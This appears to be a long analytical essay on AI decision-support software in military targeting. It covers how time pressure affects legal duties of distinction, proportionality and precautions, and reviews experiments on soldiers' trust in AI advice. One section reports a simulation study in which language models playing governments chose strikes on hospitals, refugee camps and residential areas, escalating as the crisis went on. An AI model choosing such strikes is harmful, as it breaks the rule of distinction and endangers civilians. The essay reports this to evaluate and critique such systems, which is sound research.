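The case for replacing the old procedure is strongest where one senior person had to approve every target. Deptula expects thousands or even tens of thousands of targets a day in a war with China, far more than one general could review. In a 2023 speech quoted by Modirzadeh, he also said that the risks of defeat in counterinsurgency are "generally local and recoverable," while defeat by an equally powerful enemy could change the global balance of power.

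Distance, as well as the speed of decisions, may keep lawyers out of strike decisions. Colonel Ryan Dowdy, then head of the Army's national security law division, writes in the Lieber Institute's *Multi-Domain Operations* (2024) that headquarters will have to spread out to survive enemy attacks, so commanders may not have their lawyers beside them. He considers a lawyer's presence at strike decisions good practice but not a legal requirement. He recommends training commanders thoroughly in the law before a war starts.

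These arguments do not apply equally to every target. An enemy howitzer may drive off within two minutes, so its attackers have no time to hold a meeting. One of Deptula's examples of a valuable target in China is the commander of its rocket forces, who would be in a deeply buried command center with no civilians around him. But the command center doesn't move, so a staff could study it for months before a war. Another of his examples is cutting the lines of communication between Beijing and a regional headquarters, which could involve roads, railways or networks that civilians also use.

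An anonymous Pentagon official told Air & Space Forces Magazine that using speed as an advantage brings "a much higher risk for civilians." The official added that Chinese jamming could cause weapons aimed at military targets to hit civilians. The Pentagon's 2022 plan for reducing civilian harm was meant to apply to a large war as well as to counterterrorism. The military lawyers Modirzadeh studied expect a war that leaves entire cities in rubble, so it is hard to argue that civilians will be somewhere else.

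The 2003 invasion of Iraq is a useful middle case because the coalition fought a state's army at high speed. In the first two weeks it flew about 1,500 to 2,000 sorties a day, and according to Stutz, a team supplied estimates of civilian harm around the clock. The coalition had advantages it would lack against China, and enemy fire brought down only seven of its manned aircraft in 30 days. Still, the large number of attacks did not by itself prevent checks for civilians. It is much less certain that a staff could keep checking while under attack and cut off from its network.

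The comparison with Iraq and Afghanistan may already affect how American officers behave in training. Dowdy reports that some commanders and lawyers at Army exercises still imposed the tight limits of counterinsurgency or hesitated to act. More recently, other leaders have overcorrected and treated the looser policies of large-scale combat as if the law of armed conflict had loosened too.

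## What the law requires when there are only minutes to decide

The law on attacks is the same in counterinsurgency and large-scale combat, and it sets no minimum time for a decision. An officer may lawfully approve some attacks in 20 seconds, while a month of study would not make others lawful. When time is short, the law may require fewer checks, but it never permits an attack on civilians or one that the attacker expects to cause them excessive harm.

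### What the texts require

Under Article 51(5)(b) of Additional Protocol I, a disproportionate attack counts as indiscriminate. Article 57, on precautions, first requires "constant care" to spare civilians in all military operations, then lists duties for "those who plan or decide upon an attack."

The duties to verify targets and limit harm require only what is "feasible," and the duty to warn does not apply when circumstances do not permit a warning. But the duty to refrain from a disproportionate attack has no such exception. An officer with two minutes may have to do without a second drone, and may therefore know less about who is near the target. If the officer still expects excessive harm, a lack of time does not justify the attack.

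When Britain ratified the Protocol, it declared that "feasible" means practicable or practically possible in all the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual*, a legal guide for the U.S. armed forces, uses the same definition. In the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), William Boothby, a retired Royal Air Force lawyer, calls this definition generally accepted. The definition allows troops under fire to do less to verify a target than a staff planning next week's attack. Boothby would have liked the Manual to add that attackers should use the best means of verification available, given how immediate the threat is.

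Three sections of the Manual bear directly on quick decisions, but none specifies a number of minutes. Section 5.3 requires commanders to decide in good faith on the information available to them. Section 5.4.2 applies this duty to attacks, alongside distinction, proportionality and feasible precautions. Under Section 5.10.4, the time available affects how commanders can meet the proportionality rule.

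The Pentagon revised its Law of War Manual in July 2023. According to *The Department of Defense Updates the Law of War Manual* (2024), good faith now means an "honest and genuine belief" that the target is a military objective. There is no fixed standard of proof. What is reasonable depends on the time and resources available, the danger to civilians if the decision is wrong, the danger to friendly troops, and the expected military advantage. Speculation is not enough, so an officer may not attack a man merely because he is of fighting age.

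The revision also requires commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. Earlier versions denied that this presumption existed. Commanders may still attack when they have some doubt, and the Manual says the law does not stop them from acting "at the speed of relevance," a phrase that could mean seconds or days.

Voss (2023), in *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department's Law of War*, suggests splitting time into two parts: the time required to gather more information, and the time available before the military advantage changes or the danger to friendly troops becomes immediate. An officer who needs 90 seconds to check a video feed, and has three minutes before the target is likely to leave, has time to check. If the check takes ten minutes, the officer must decide without it. Voss also reports fears that the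 vague wording could make commanders too afraid to act, and opposite fears that commanders could exploit it because a court can hardly test their good faith.

### Why AI might help a commander comply

Ezekannagha, the artillery officer who described how counterfire works, makes the legal case for these systems in a second Lieber Institute article, also from April 2026. She assumes that Maven, TITAN and ASTARTE are lawful in themselves and asks how using them affects a commander's duties.

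Enemy artillery is always a military objective, so an officer directing counterfire doesn't have to decide whether the target is military, which is the hardest question with a truck or a house. But guns move, so the officer still has to consider whether the point radar located will be a valid target when the shell lands.

The precautions the law requires also depend on the time available. The same rules cover reactive and proactive counterfire, but more precautions are feasible in a planned attack. When a gun has just fired, a commander who acts in good faith may take fewer. A staff that uses Maven to plan an attack on a gun has time to study how the enemy behaves, validate the target and look more closely at the danger to civilians, so the law requires it to take more precautions.

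In either case, the law requires more of commanders who have better information. Ezekannagha argues that good faith includes a duty to consider relevant information that is accessible and usable, and software makes more information usable within a minute. If TITAN can display a recent image of the launch point, an officer who fires without opening it has a weaker claim to have acted in good faith. Commanders don't have to accept every recommendation, and no rule obliges an army to buy a particular system. But in her view, commanders who have these systems must learn how they work and build them into their procedures.

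Finally, she argues that using AI can itself be a feasible precaution. ASTARTE, for instance, gives a commander a better picture of what is in the area, which could prevent accidental harm. An urgent mission may permit fewer precautions, but the software makes more of them practicable, so an army with working software will find it harder to claim that it had no time to check the area.

Ezekannagha attaches three conditions to this. Operators must be able to edit the fire commands the software generates. Units must keep training people who can evaluate the choice of weapon and its effects without the software. They must also regularly check that the commander's guidance in the system is current. If operators cannot change or override a command, she argues, the system is in effect deciding on distinction or proportionality, even if a human formally authorizes the shot.

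She also recommends five standing procedures. Units should "scrub" the system's inputs on a schedule, including target databases, assumptions about the environment and communication links. Each level of command should name the people responsible for the system, so the task does not fall to contractors by default. Operators should learn to recognize flawed or incomplete inputs. Units should specify who may change the no-strike list, the rules for choosing weapons and the settings for estimating civilian harm. Fires cells should regularly practice scenarios that test legal judgment as well as communications.

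These procedures matter because an error in the system can affect every mission. If the no-strike list is out of date, a hundred officers acting in good faith can all make the same mistake. Ezekannagha calls this a risk of systemic noncompliance. It is also a good reason to doubt that human approval is enough to make an attack lawful.

### Why critics object to numerical answers

Legal scholars who criticize AI decision support systems argue that proportionality has to be judged for each attack in its context. The rule compares civilian lives with military advantage, and the two have no common unit. Lawyers usually ask what a reasonable military commander would have concluded. Reasonable commanders may disagree, and these critics see that disagreement as part of the rule rather than an error that software should remove.

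A machine-learning model compares a new case with patterns in old ones. A model trained on a thousand past strikes that commanders approved may predict quite accurately whether a commander would approve the next one, but that does not show that the earlier approvals were right. The model may also have no data on what makes the new case unusual, such as a family that moved into a previously empty building yesterday.

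Armies used numbers in this way long before AI. In Vietnam, the U.S. military tried to measure its progress with the Hamlet Evaluation System, which turned reports on enemy presence and government control into scores. People manipulated the data, and the scores did not reflect conditions in the villages. Later software for estimating civilian harm often left out secondary explosions and longer-term damage. A precise estimate can make an officer more confident than the evidence warrants.

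The non-combatant casualty cut-off value was the maximum number of expected civilian deaths a commander could accept without asking a higher headquarters. The U.S. military meant it as a rule about who could approve a strike, not as a legal limit. But critics argue that a cut-off of ten, for example, makes nine expected deaths look acceptable, even if the target is a single low-ranking fighter. This is anchoring, the tendency to judge things against the first number one sees. The Pentagon had dropped these values from its doctrine by 2018.

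Critics also think that an emphasis on proportionality gets the order wrong. Attackers should first look for ways to avoid harming civilians, such as using a smaller weapon or striking at a different hour. If they cannot avoid all the harm, they then have to ask whether what remains would be excessive. A system that starts by comparing estimated civilian deaths with a limit may lead its users to skip the search for a safer option.

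A defender of Ezekannagha's view could reply that, without software, an officer ordering counterfire may have only a grid reference and a minute to use it, and rarely has time for a long discussion with experienced officers. A software estimate that 12 people live near the target could prompt the officer to hold fire. Ezekannagha does not want the machine to settle proportionality, and she considers the legal risk greatest when a commander treats that question as already decided.

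The critics' best answer is that officers may not consider the information on their screens. An officer with 30 seconds may leave an editable fire command unchanged. A legal duty to exercise judgment does not remove automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. Critics want pauses and checkpoints, and more time for the riskiest decisions. Some guns would get away during a pause, but the law already requires attackers to check or hold fire in some cases, even if a lawful target escapes as a result.

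The disagreement is partly about different kinds of software. A program that labels an attack "proportionate" is very hard to defend, because it presents the legal conclusion as an output. A program that displays a fresh image, or warns that a building is within 50 meters, supplies facts that a commander ought to have, though what it displays first and what it leaves out still influence the decision. Ezekannagha's systems mostly supply facts and recommend targets and weapons, but she also wants commanders to build proportionality guidance into them, which brings them closer to what the critics fear.

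Some lawyers go further than Ezekannagha and deny that the rules on precautions require a human to make the judgment. They argue that the rules prescribe an analysis, which a future machine might do as well as a person or better. Critics respond that the treaty places these duties on people who plan or decide on attacks, and that a commander remains responsible for the result. A human still approves the shot in today's counterfire, so the dispute matters less now than it will if the delay caused by that approval becomes the main reason for removing it.

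### When an army chooses its own pace

Three officers might each have 90 seconds to approve an attack for different reasons. One is being shelled. Another is watching a rocket launcher drive toward a tunnel. The third receives 40 requests an hour because the army bought faster software and assigned only one person to approve them. The usual definition of "feasible" refers to the circumstances at the time and does not distinguish between time pressure caused by the enemy and time pressure the army created itself.

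The overloaded officer has a partial excuse, because lawyers judge the decision on what was practicable at that moment, and nobody can expect an officer to find more staff in the middle of a shift. Voss also reads feasibility as a standard of due diligence that allows for competing demands on time and resources. In a large war, there will be too few drones and legal advisers for every target. An army may also have good reasons for wanting speed, since an enemy gun that survives can kill its soldiers.

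But the duties in Article 57 begin before anyone sits down at the screen. Its duty of constant care covers military operations as a whole, and its specific precautions bind those who plan attacks as well as those who approve them. An article in Just Security argues that constant care must guide decisions at the strategic, operational and tactical levels. Boothby provisionally extends the duty of good faith to people who buy, test and install automated systems for countering very fast threats. Neither was writing about approval queues, but the same reasoning could make senior officers responsible for setting a pace that leaves their subordinates no time to check.

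On this view, self-imposed urgency may excuse the officer who approves the attack but not the people who organized the work. If tests before a war show that a proper review takes three minutes, and planners allow 90 seconds to meet a target for the number of strikes, they have chosen to skip part of the review. They would need a military reason for that, and a higher strike count is a poor one. The treaty has no express rule to this effect, so a government could still argue that only the officer's circumstances at the time matter.

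Voss's distinction also helps an overloaded officer. If the target is an ammunition depot, the officer may have several days to decide, whatever deadline the software displays, and can let the request wait while dealing with a gun that is firing. The officer should therefore ask what would happen if the decision took five minutes longer. If the only consequence is a longer queue, the pressure comes from the organization rather than the battle.

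The same applies to an army that relies only on reactive counterfire. If its staff have known for a week that enemy guns use a particular village, they could have studied the buildings, asked for recent images and chosen suitable weapons. Once the guns fire, it may be too late to do any of that, and the army would be partly responsible for the hurry.

### Legal decisions made in advance

Armies can prepare some legal decisions in advance. Attack guidance matches each type of target with a type of fire, for example two guided rockets for a rocket launcher. No-strike lists and rules of engagement also save time, because an officer can apply them without redoing the reasoning behind them. Ezekannagha accepts attack guidance as a way to implement the proportionality rule and wants units to put their existing procedures into the software.

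This approach lets lawyers write the guidance away from shelling and compare different cases. Their commander can reject it, and others can test it in exercises. A prepared rule also protects against some bad decisions by tired officers. For example, if the guidance bans unguided shells within 200 meters of a hospital, officers don't have to work out that limit in the middle of the night.

Commanders also decide on delegation in advance. Under the Manual, subordinates may make the judgments for a commander unless ordered otherwise. A well-trained captain with a current image may well make them better than a general with an old one. Ezekannagha suggests that better information may let commanders lawfully delegate more, but warns them against handing decisions to whoever happens to be operating the system.

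Guidance written in advance cannot account for facts that emerge later. A lawyer can decide beforehand that enemy howitzers are lawful targets, but cannot know how many people will be sheltering beside one at the time of a strike. The military advantage of destroying a gun also changes, and is greater while the gun is shelling a bridge that troops are crossing than after they have all crossed. Voss considers it impossible to fix acceptable levels of doubt before an operation, because they depend so heavily on the situation.

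Lists also go out of date. The Manual's examples of feasible precautions include reviewing approved targets at reasonable intervals and whenever new information warrants it. A no-strike list can omit a clinic that opened last week, and officers may mistake that omission for permission to attack.

Guidance works best when it narrows the choices but leaves the final decision open. It can rule out certain weapons near homes, or require a new image before an attack in a village. It should not set a number of civilian deaths that is always acceptable in an attack on a howitzer, because that number depends on facts nobody has when writing the guidance.

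### A gun beside an inhabited building

This case and its figures are invented. At night, several shells land near a friendly infantry company, and a radar traces them to a point at the edge of a village, 40 meters from a two-story apartment house. An image from two hours earlier shows cars outside the house and lights in the windows, and software estimates that 12 people live there. An officer has three minutes to decide whether to attack, and a guided rocket would take another minute to arrive.

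The gun is a lawful target, but as far as the officer knows, the apartment house is not. By putting the gun there, the enemy may have broken its duty under Article 58 to avoid, as far as feasible, placing military objectives near densely populated areas. Under Article 51(8), such a breach does not release the attacker from any of its obligations to the residents.

Software can check the no-strike list and the positions of friendly troops in a few seconds. A match would stop the mission, but finding none proves little. A drone could have the gun's position in view within 90 seconds, which would leave 90 seconds to look and decide. Because this check is practicable, the officer should send the drone unless it is protecting troops elsewhere.

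Checking the radar point before firing is also useful militarily. If the crew leaves within 90 seconds, as Havlík and colleagues advise, it will be gone well before a rocket can arrive, four minutes after the radar report. Firing without checking could endanger the residents and hit only a field.

Suppose the drone shows that the crew is still there and loading another shell. Stopping the crew's fire on the infantry company would be a concrete and direct advantage. The officer still has to choose the weapon. A volley of unguided shells would probably hit the apartment house, while one guided rocket might do little more than break its windows. An attack with the rocket would probably be lawful, even if the officer expected broken glass to injure a few residents. Reasonable commanders could disagree about how many injuries would be too many.

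If the drone shows only tire tracks, the officer must cancel the attack. The decision is harder if the gun has stopped firing and cloud hides the village. Suppose the officer thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the gun is still there. The rocket then has at most a one-in-five chance of destroying it, but the residents are in just as much danger. The officer should probably hold fire until the gun shoots again and the radar locates it again. Soldiers could die during the wait, so evidence that the crew usually stays and fires again from the same place would strengthen the case for attacking now.

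In all three situations, a crude program could display the same message: two expected civilian casualties, a limit of five for this officer, and a recommendation to fire. The numbers might be right, but the limit determines who may approve the attack, and the message leaves out whether the gun is still there. This supports the critics' point that a correct estimate can distract from the fact that should decide whether to fire.

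The case also shows why Ezekannagha's conditions have to work in practice. If the software recommends the volley, the officer needs to be able to replace it with the rocket within seconds. If the change sends the mission back through a two-minute airspace check, the officer may be tempted to keep the volley. A unit could test for this in an exercise by timing how long it takes to change a fire command as well as to accept one.

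### What different standards ask of the officer

A 2026 article in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional discussion forum, compares the phrases governments use for the human role in such decisions. A U.S. directive of January 2023 calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, so it is at most an indirect guide to software that only recommends a target. Britain uses the phrase "appropriate human oversight," and NATO refers to appropriate levels of judgment and care, with clear human responsibility.

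In September 2025, 42 states, not including Australia, advocated "meaningful human control" in a joint statement on autonomous weapons. Lawyers have not agreed on what makes control meaningful, but the phrase usually implies that a person understands the system and the situation well enough to change or stop the attack. An advance directive is a different kind of safeguard, in which a commander records beforehand which targets forces may attack and under what conditions. The people or machines that carry out the mission must stay within those limits.

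All of these standards follow the same rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions. They differ in how much of the work of applying those rules is left for the final minutes.

| Standard | Before the mission | In the final three minutes | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Appropriate human judgment | Design the system and train people so that they can exercise judgment | Weigh the evidence and decide | "Appropriate" may shrink to fit the time left |
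| Meaningful human control | Make sure the officer understands the system and can intervene | Understand the recommendation, then approve, change or refuse it | No agreed test of what is meaningful |
| Advance directives | Set permitted targets, weapons and conditions | Confirm that the conditions still hold | Facts that nobody foresaw |

For the gun beside the apartment house, appropriate human judgment would give the officer the most freedom. The officer could reasonably decide with or without the drone, depending on what else it was doing. Meaningful human control would also require the officer to know that the recommendation rested on a two-hour-old image and to be able to change the weapon in time. An officer missing either would have only nominal control. An advance directive could require a fresh look at any gun within 100 meters of a home, which would forbid the shot if cloud blocked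 the view.

A directive of this kind is the easiest to follow under pressure and to check afterwards. But it would sometimes forbid a lawful attack, for instance if the gun kept firing through the cloud and the radar confirmed its position with every shell. A commander could write in an exception for that, but every exception adds something for the officer to remember, and there will always be another case that nobody thought of. A directive therefore works better as a minimum requirement that leaves the officer free to refuse an attack it would permit.

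The Cove's article describes how little a general standard may help when a commander must decide quickly. In its scenario, software supplied by an allied country recommends a target at 2:47 a.m., with a confidence score of 0.94. Allied analysts whom the commander has never met have studied the target for 16 hours. The commander has 90 seconds to decide, including 30 seconds for the legal adviser, and neither has a procedure for this situation. The commander asks whether they are working to the ally's standard or their own, invents a quick check, and approves the strike. The strike goes well, which the article attributes to luck.

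Even if a score of 0.94 is well calibrated, about six in every hundred identifications with that score will be wrong. The score also does not measure how many civilians are nearby or whether the harm to them would be excessive. The article suggests that the operator read out the recommendation, the score, the model's name and the source of the data, and that the commander acknowledge each aloud. It also proposes a second approver for riskier strikes, a warning when the training data are suspect, and a review afterwards that records which model the unit used.

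Its most practical proposal is a script of five questions for the legal adviser. They cover whether the evidence identifies a lawful target without the AI, whether the proportionality assessment holds, where the data came from, whether Australian rules permit the strike, and what the commander would ask with ten more seconds. An adviser with 30 seconds would have six for each question and its answer, so the staff would have to establish most of the answers before the recommendation reached the commander. The last question is useful only if the commander can take the ten seconds.

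## What experiments show about judgment under time pressure

Psychology experiments can help answer whether 90 seconds is long enough to judge an attack. In recent years researchers have asked thousands of people, including cadets and serving soldiers, to identify aircraft, approve strikes or shoot at figures on a screen while receiving advice from software. This research has focused mostly on how far people trust the software, and much less on how time pressure affects their judgment.

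An officer who wrongly approves a target after 20 seconds may have run out of time, stopped paying attention after 40 similar requests, or accepted a recommendation that appeared on the screen before they had formed their own view. A rushed officer needs more time, an overloaded one needs more colleagues, and one who trusts the screen too much may need a different display. People often treat these as one problem because armies that speed up fire support with AI usually cut the time per decision, raise the number of decisions per hour and add a recommendation all at once.

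### Advice from a machine

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes an early experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Each participant saw ten partly hidden aircraft and had 10 or 7 seconds to decide whether each was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, a teammate described as either a human analyst or an AI algorithm then gave an opinion, and the participant could change their answer.

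People with the least background in AI switched their answers about 20% of the time after receiving the algorithm's advice. The rate peaked at 25% among people who knew a little more and fell to 16% among those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which a little knowledge makes people overconfident. Switching was sometimes reasonable, however, because participants had identified only 53% of the practice aircraft correctly, barely better than guessing.

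For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's academy, in May 2025 and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. They counted errors only in the easier rounds, where a careful look was enough to find the right answer. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of these rounds, compared with 9.0% for the civilians.

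Judging from the totals, these appear to be shares of all trials with AI advice, including the roughly half in which the advice was right. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as sex and practice scores, they estimated that 8.3% of cadets' answers and 18.2% of civilians' followed it. Those are better estimates of how often bad advice does harm.

The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in 44–45% of trials, which would make ignoring good advice a much more common mistake than following bad advice. That figure is hard to accept because it probably includes many trials in which cadets were already right and kept their answer. The cadets had 516 trials, and the advice was correct in about 258 of them. Correct advice contradicts a cadet only when the cadet's first answer was wrong, which would have happened about 129 times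 if the cadets had been guessing, and less often if they did better than chance. Yet the paper reports 229 rejections. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the software from confidence in a first answer.

It is also unclear why the cadets did better. They correctly identified 77% of the practice aircraft, compared with 52% for the civilians, and they took the survey three years later, when AI was more familiar. The cadets still did better after adjustment for practice scores and knowledge of AI, so West Point's training may have helped. But people were not randomly assigned to West Point, and the two groups differ in many other ways.

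A more realistic study, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), tested a replica of a real AI targeting system in two experiments with 2,015 serving Israeli military personnel. According to its abstract, which the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) reposted in *AI for Military Support*, the study found "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion," a reluctance to rely on software, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage.

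*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports a study that Shereshevsky conducted with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software. This gap disappeared when they received more detailed information. The researchers found no automation bias, though Shereshevsky stresses that this is a single study with clear limits.

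This is good evidence that soldiers will not approve everything a machine proposes, but weaker evidence that they will approve the right strikes. If the software is more accurate than the analysts, reluctance to use it could lead to worse decisions. When more detail leads participants to treat the two sources alike, they may have become better judges or may only feel more comfortable.

*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, reports a smaller Australian experiment. In August and September 2024, 81 officer cadets watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds each and had to decide whether to shoot a stranger who came near friendly soldiers. Some clips carried labels like those of object-recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong. Neither the correct labels nor the wrong ones made a statistically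 significant difference.

The cadets made many mistakes that correct labels could have prevented. In one set of clips, the stranger carried either a rifle or a camera. The published coefficients imply that, in the sharper footage, cadets decided correctly about 93% of the time when it was a rifle but only about 29% of the time when it was a camera, meaning they shot most of the people carrying cameras. Correct labels did not noticeably reduce these mistakes. Dobos and colleagues had warned everyone that the labels could be wrong, which may have led the cadets to ignore them all. With only 81 participants, the experiment could also have missed a modest effect.

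These results may differ because of how much the participants could see for themselves. The Australians watched the stranger directly and relied on what they saw. The West Point cadets could check an aircraft's wings and tail against a guide. The Israelis judged information that someone or something else had gathered, and its source affected their judgments. Like the Israelis, an officer who orders counterfire on a radar point usually has to judge information gathered elsewhere.

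### Shorter deadlines and longer queues

None of these experiments isolates the effect of a shorter deadline. In Horowitz and Kahn's harder rounds, people switched about 3.5 percentage points more often after AI advice, but those rounds combined a shorter time limit with a more heavily hidden aircraft, so either could have caused the increase. The time limit also applied to the first identification, which participants made before they saw any advice. An officer at a fires desk, by contrast, already has the advice and must check it under time pressure.

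Horowitz and Kahn regarded the effect of time pressure as settled by earlier research and did not set out to test it. That research, much of it on pilots and other civilian users, suggests that time limits make automation bias more likely. This is a reasonable starting assumption for soldiers too, but it does not show how much worse a decision gets when the time allowed falls from three minutes to one.

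The effect of workload is even less clear. Participants in the aircraft and shooting experiments made only ten or twelve decisions each, so they had little chance to get tired or bored. The Army targeter who found himself clicking "accept" again and again had presumably made far more. To separate workload from haste, researchers could give every officer 60 seconds per target but send five targets an hour to one group and 50 to another. Any difference between the groups' decisions would then come from fatigue, habit or the lack of breaks.

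More decisions could increase the harm even if officers judge every target correctly. Shereshevsky and the law professor Yuval Shany make this argument, which Shereshevsky describes as theoretical. The law permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require them, and armies have always left many alone, partly because they could not find and strike them all. Software that finds lawful targets much faster weakens that practical limit. One response Shereshevsky and Shany consider is to presume an AI-assisted strike illegal when expected civilian harm exceeds a fixed threshold. Critics of the old casualty cut-offs would presumably object to this threshold too.

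### What senior officers say they would trust

The officers who will decide how armies use these systems are mostly older than the cadets. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the U.S. Army and Naval War Colleges, which prepare people for senior command. In this conjoint experiment, each officer rated a series of invented systems whose features varied at random, so comparing the ratings shows how much each feature mattered to them.

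Civilian deaths affected trust most. On a trust scale from 0 to 1, a system that caused the highest number of civilian deaths in the survey scored 0.31 lower than one that caused almost none. The highest level of precision raised trust by 0.11 compared with a moderate level. Full autonomy lowered trust by 0.09, and international regulation raised it by about the same amount. The officers were especially wary of fully autonomous systems that carry out strikes, and one wanted more than 95% precision from any such system if no human could be held accountable.

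The Israeli soldiers' reluctance to approve AI-recommended strikes with heavy collateral damage is consistent with these findings. But Lushenko asked officers about trust and did not observe them making decisions. The nine features he varied did not include speed, and he acknowledges that a survey cannot reproduce the anxiety and lack of sleep of a real crisis. An officer who distrusts a system when surveyed may still accept its recommendation in a crisis because there is no time to do anything else.

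### Language models choosing targets

The quality of the recommendation matters as much as the officer's response to it, and some recommendations now come from language models. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) tested how three of these models handle legal limits on targets. In each simulation, a single model played all six countries in a 14-turn crisis. Each country could take up to three actions per turn from a list of 30. Fifteen of the listed actions were strikes, five each on military targets, dual-use targets such as bridges and power stations, and civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps. Drinkall ran 30 simulations per model, ten each set in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

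| Model | Simulations with any civilian strike | Civilian strikes per simulation | Dual-use strikes per simulation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA-3.1 | about 67% | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | about 33% | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini-2.5 | about 17% | 0.90 | 14.77 |

A simulation allows up to 252 actions, so even LLaMA-3.1 used only a little over 1% of them on civilian targets, though a player that followed the rule of distinction would have struck none. Strikes on dual-use targets can be lawful, but they require a proportionality assessment. The region made little difference to how often the models struck civilian targets. The only statistically significant difference in the number of these strikes was between LLaMA-3.1 and Gemini-2.5.

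The models also chose more harmful kinds of target as the crisis went on. Drinkall gave each type of civilian or dual-use target a fixed number of expected deaths, from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential area, based on three past attacks of each kind. The average expected deaths per strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. These estimates are too crude to predict real casualties, but they do show the shift in targets.

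The list of actions may have encouraged this, since half of the options were strikes. Drinkall had no human players for comparison, and the models were playing governments, not advising an artillery officer with a radar point. All three models are well behind those available in late 2026. It is unclear whether anyone has run the same test on newer models, which may behave differently. An army could run the simulations fairly cheaply on any model it plans to use.

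### Remedies and what they cost in time

Training takes no time during a mission, so it is the most attractive remedy for an army that wants to fire quickly. The West Point results are encouraging, but no experiment here chose soldiers at random for training and compared them with untrained soldiers. Horowitz and Kahn's curve is also a reason to be careful with short courses. If people who know a little about AI rely on it more than those who know nothing, an afternoon's briefing could make officers trust it more without teaching them when to doubt it.

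Displaying the software's reliability adds only a second or two. In the aircraft experiment, the researchers described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still in testing, but they randomized whether the advice was correct, so both kinds were equally likely to be right. Cadets switched answers nearly twice as often for the "extensively tested" advisers. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, but the cadets were responding sensibly to an uninformative label. A confidence score in a fires cell would have the same influence, so somebody has to check beforehand that targets scored at 90% are correct nine times out of ten.

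Explanations add time because the officer has to read them. A reader who commented on Schneier's post says that the second Israeli experiment added three pieces of source data to each scenario. If an officer needed ten seconds to read each piece, a mission would take 30 seconds longer. Romeo and Conti warn in a 2025 review, cited by Kahn and colleagues, that explanations can increase misplaced trust if they are too simple or too demanding. They found that the most effective designs make people critically examine the software's output and verify it independently.

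One way to do that is to show the officer the evidence before the recommendation. All participants in the aircraft experiments worked in this order, which may partly explain why cadets so rarely followed bad advice. The researchers did not test the reverse order, so the benefit is a guess. The first look at the evidence took at most ten seconds in the experiments, but an officer studying a village would need longer.

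These experiments did not test forced pauses or second reviewers, but the time they would take is easy to calculate. At 15 targets an hour, a compulsory 30-second pause before every approval would take 7.5 minutes of each hour, which a single officer could probably manage. At Maven's average of 208 targets an hour, the pauses would total 104 minutes every hour, and the unit would need almost two extra people to cover them. In urgent counterfire, where the whole process takes one to two minutes at best, a 30-second pause would equal a quarter to half of that time. A unit could limit the pause to targets near homes, where the extra time is most likely to matter.

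A second reviewer who works at the same time as the first adds little delay but doubles the number of people needed. One who works afterwards adds the full length of another review. The second reviewer should not see the first one's answer, because a colleague's approval could influence their judgment, just as a recommendation from the AI could.

There is a case for fixing an algorithm's errors earlier. Modern War Institute's *Designing Lethal Decisions* argues that a human override at the last moment is the least reliable way to correct them, because time is short. Marijan argues in *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* that commanders and operators should have enough training, time and authority to question what the software recommends. Both are arguments rather than experiments, and they are compatible. Better testing beforehand would leave fewer errors for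 the officer to catch, but the officer would still need time to catch the rest.

### From cadets to a fires cell

More accurate software can make people less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varied. In an invented example, a program gets 100 targets in 1,000 wrong, and wary officers catch 95 of them. A better program gets only 20 wrong, but officers who have learned to trust it catch only ten, so they miss ten mistakes instead of five. The advice in the aircraft experiments was wrong about half the time, so those experiments are a poor guide to how an officer behaves after months with software that is nearly always right.

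The tasks differ too, because telling a friendly aircraft from a hostile one or a rifle from a camera has a correct answer, while a judgment about proportionality often does not. The Israeli study comes closest because its participants had to consider collateral damage, but they too were safe from the consequences. A real fires cell also works as a team, perhaps with a legal adviser, and its members may be exhausted or under fire. Stress could make them rely more on the software, or make them ignore the software and stick to a first impression.

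Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Saying "AI"* that criticisms of one type of military AI do not always apply to another. Reassuring results may not transfer either. Cadets who ignored a label on a video might still accept Maven's ranking of targets if they had no time to open the sources behind it. The experiments are good evidence that soldiers do not automatically defer to machines, but the error rates are specific to the tasks tested.

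Kahn and colleagues recommend testing sergeants, mid-career officers and whole teams next. They also point out that if a unit's procedures tell officers to accept every recommendation above a certain score, and the score is set too low, officers who follow orders will approve bad targets even without automation bias.

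## What investigations of strikes show about speed and error

Investigating a real strike can show where a mistake began. The most important recent case is an American missile attack on a girls' school in the southern Iranian town of Minab on February 28, 2026. It happened on the first day of a U.S.-Israeli air campaign in which American staff used the Maven Smart System on a large scale. The U.S. military has not published its findings, so most of the public account comes from journalists and their unnamed sources.

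### The school in Minab

*When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis from Just Security, reconstructs the strike on the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school, which shared a block with buildings of the Revolutionary Guard's navy. Between 170 and 264 students, most of them girls aged 7 to 12, were at school when the first of three missiles hit the compound between 10:00 and 10:45 in the morning. The principal reportedly moved the children into an inner prayer room and called their parents to collect them. The second missile hit that room, and the third probably landed close by. The evidence points to Tomahawk cruise missiles, which only the United States is known to operate in this war.

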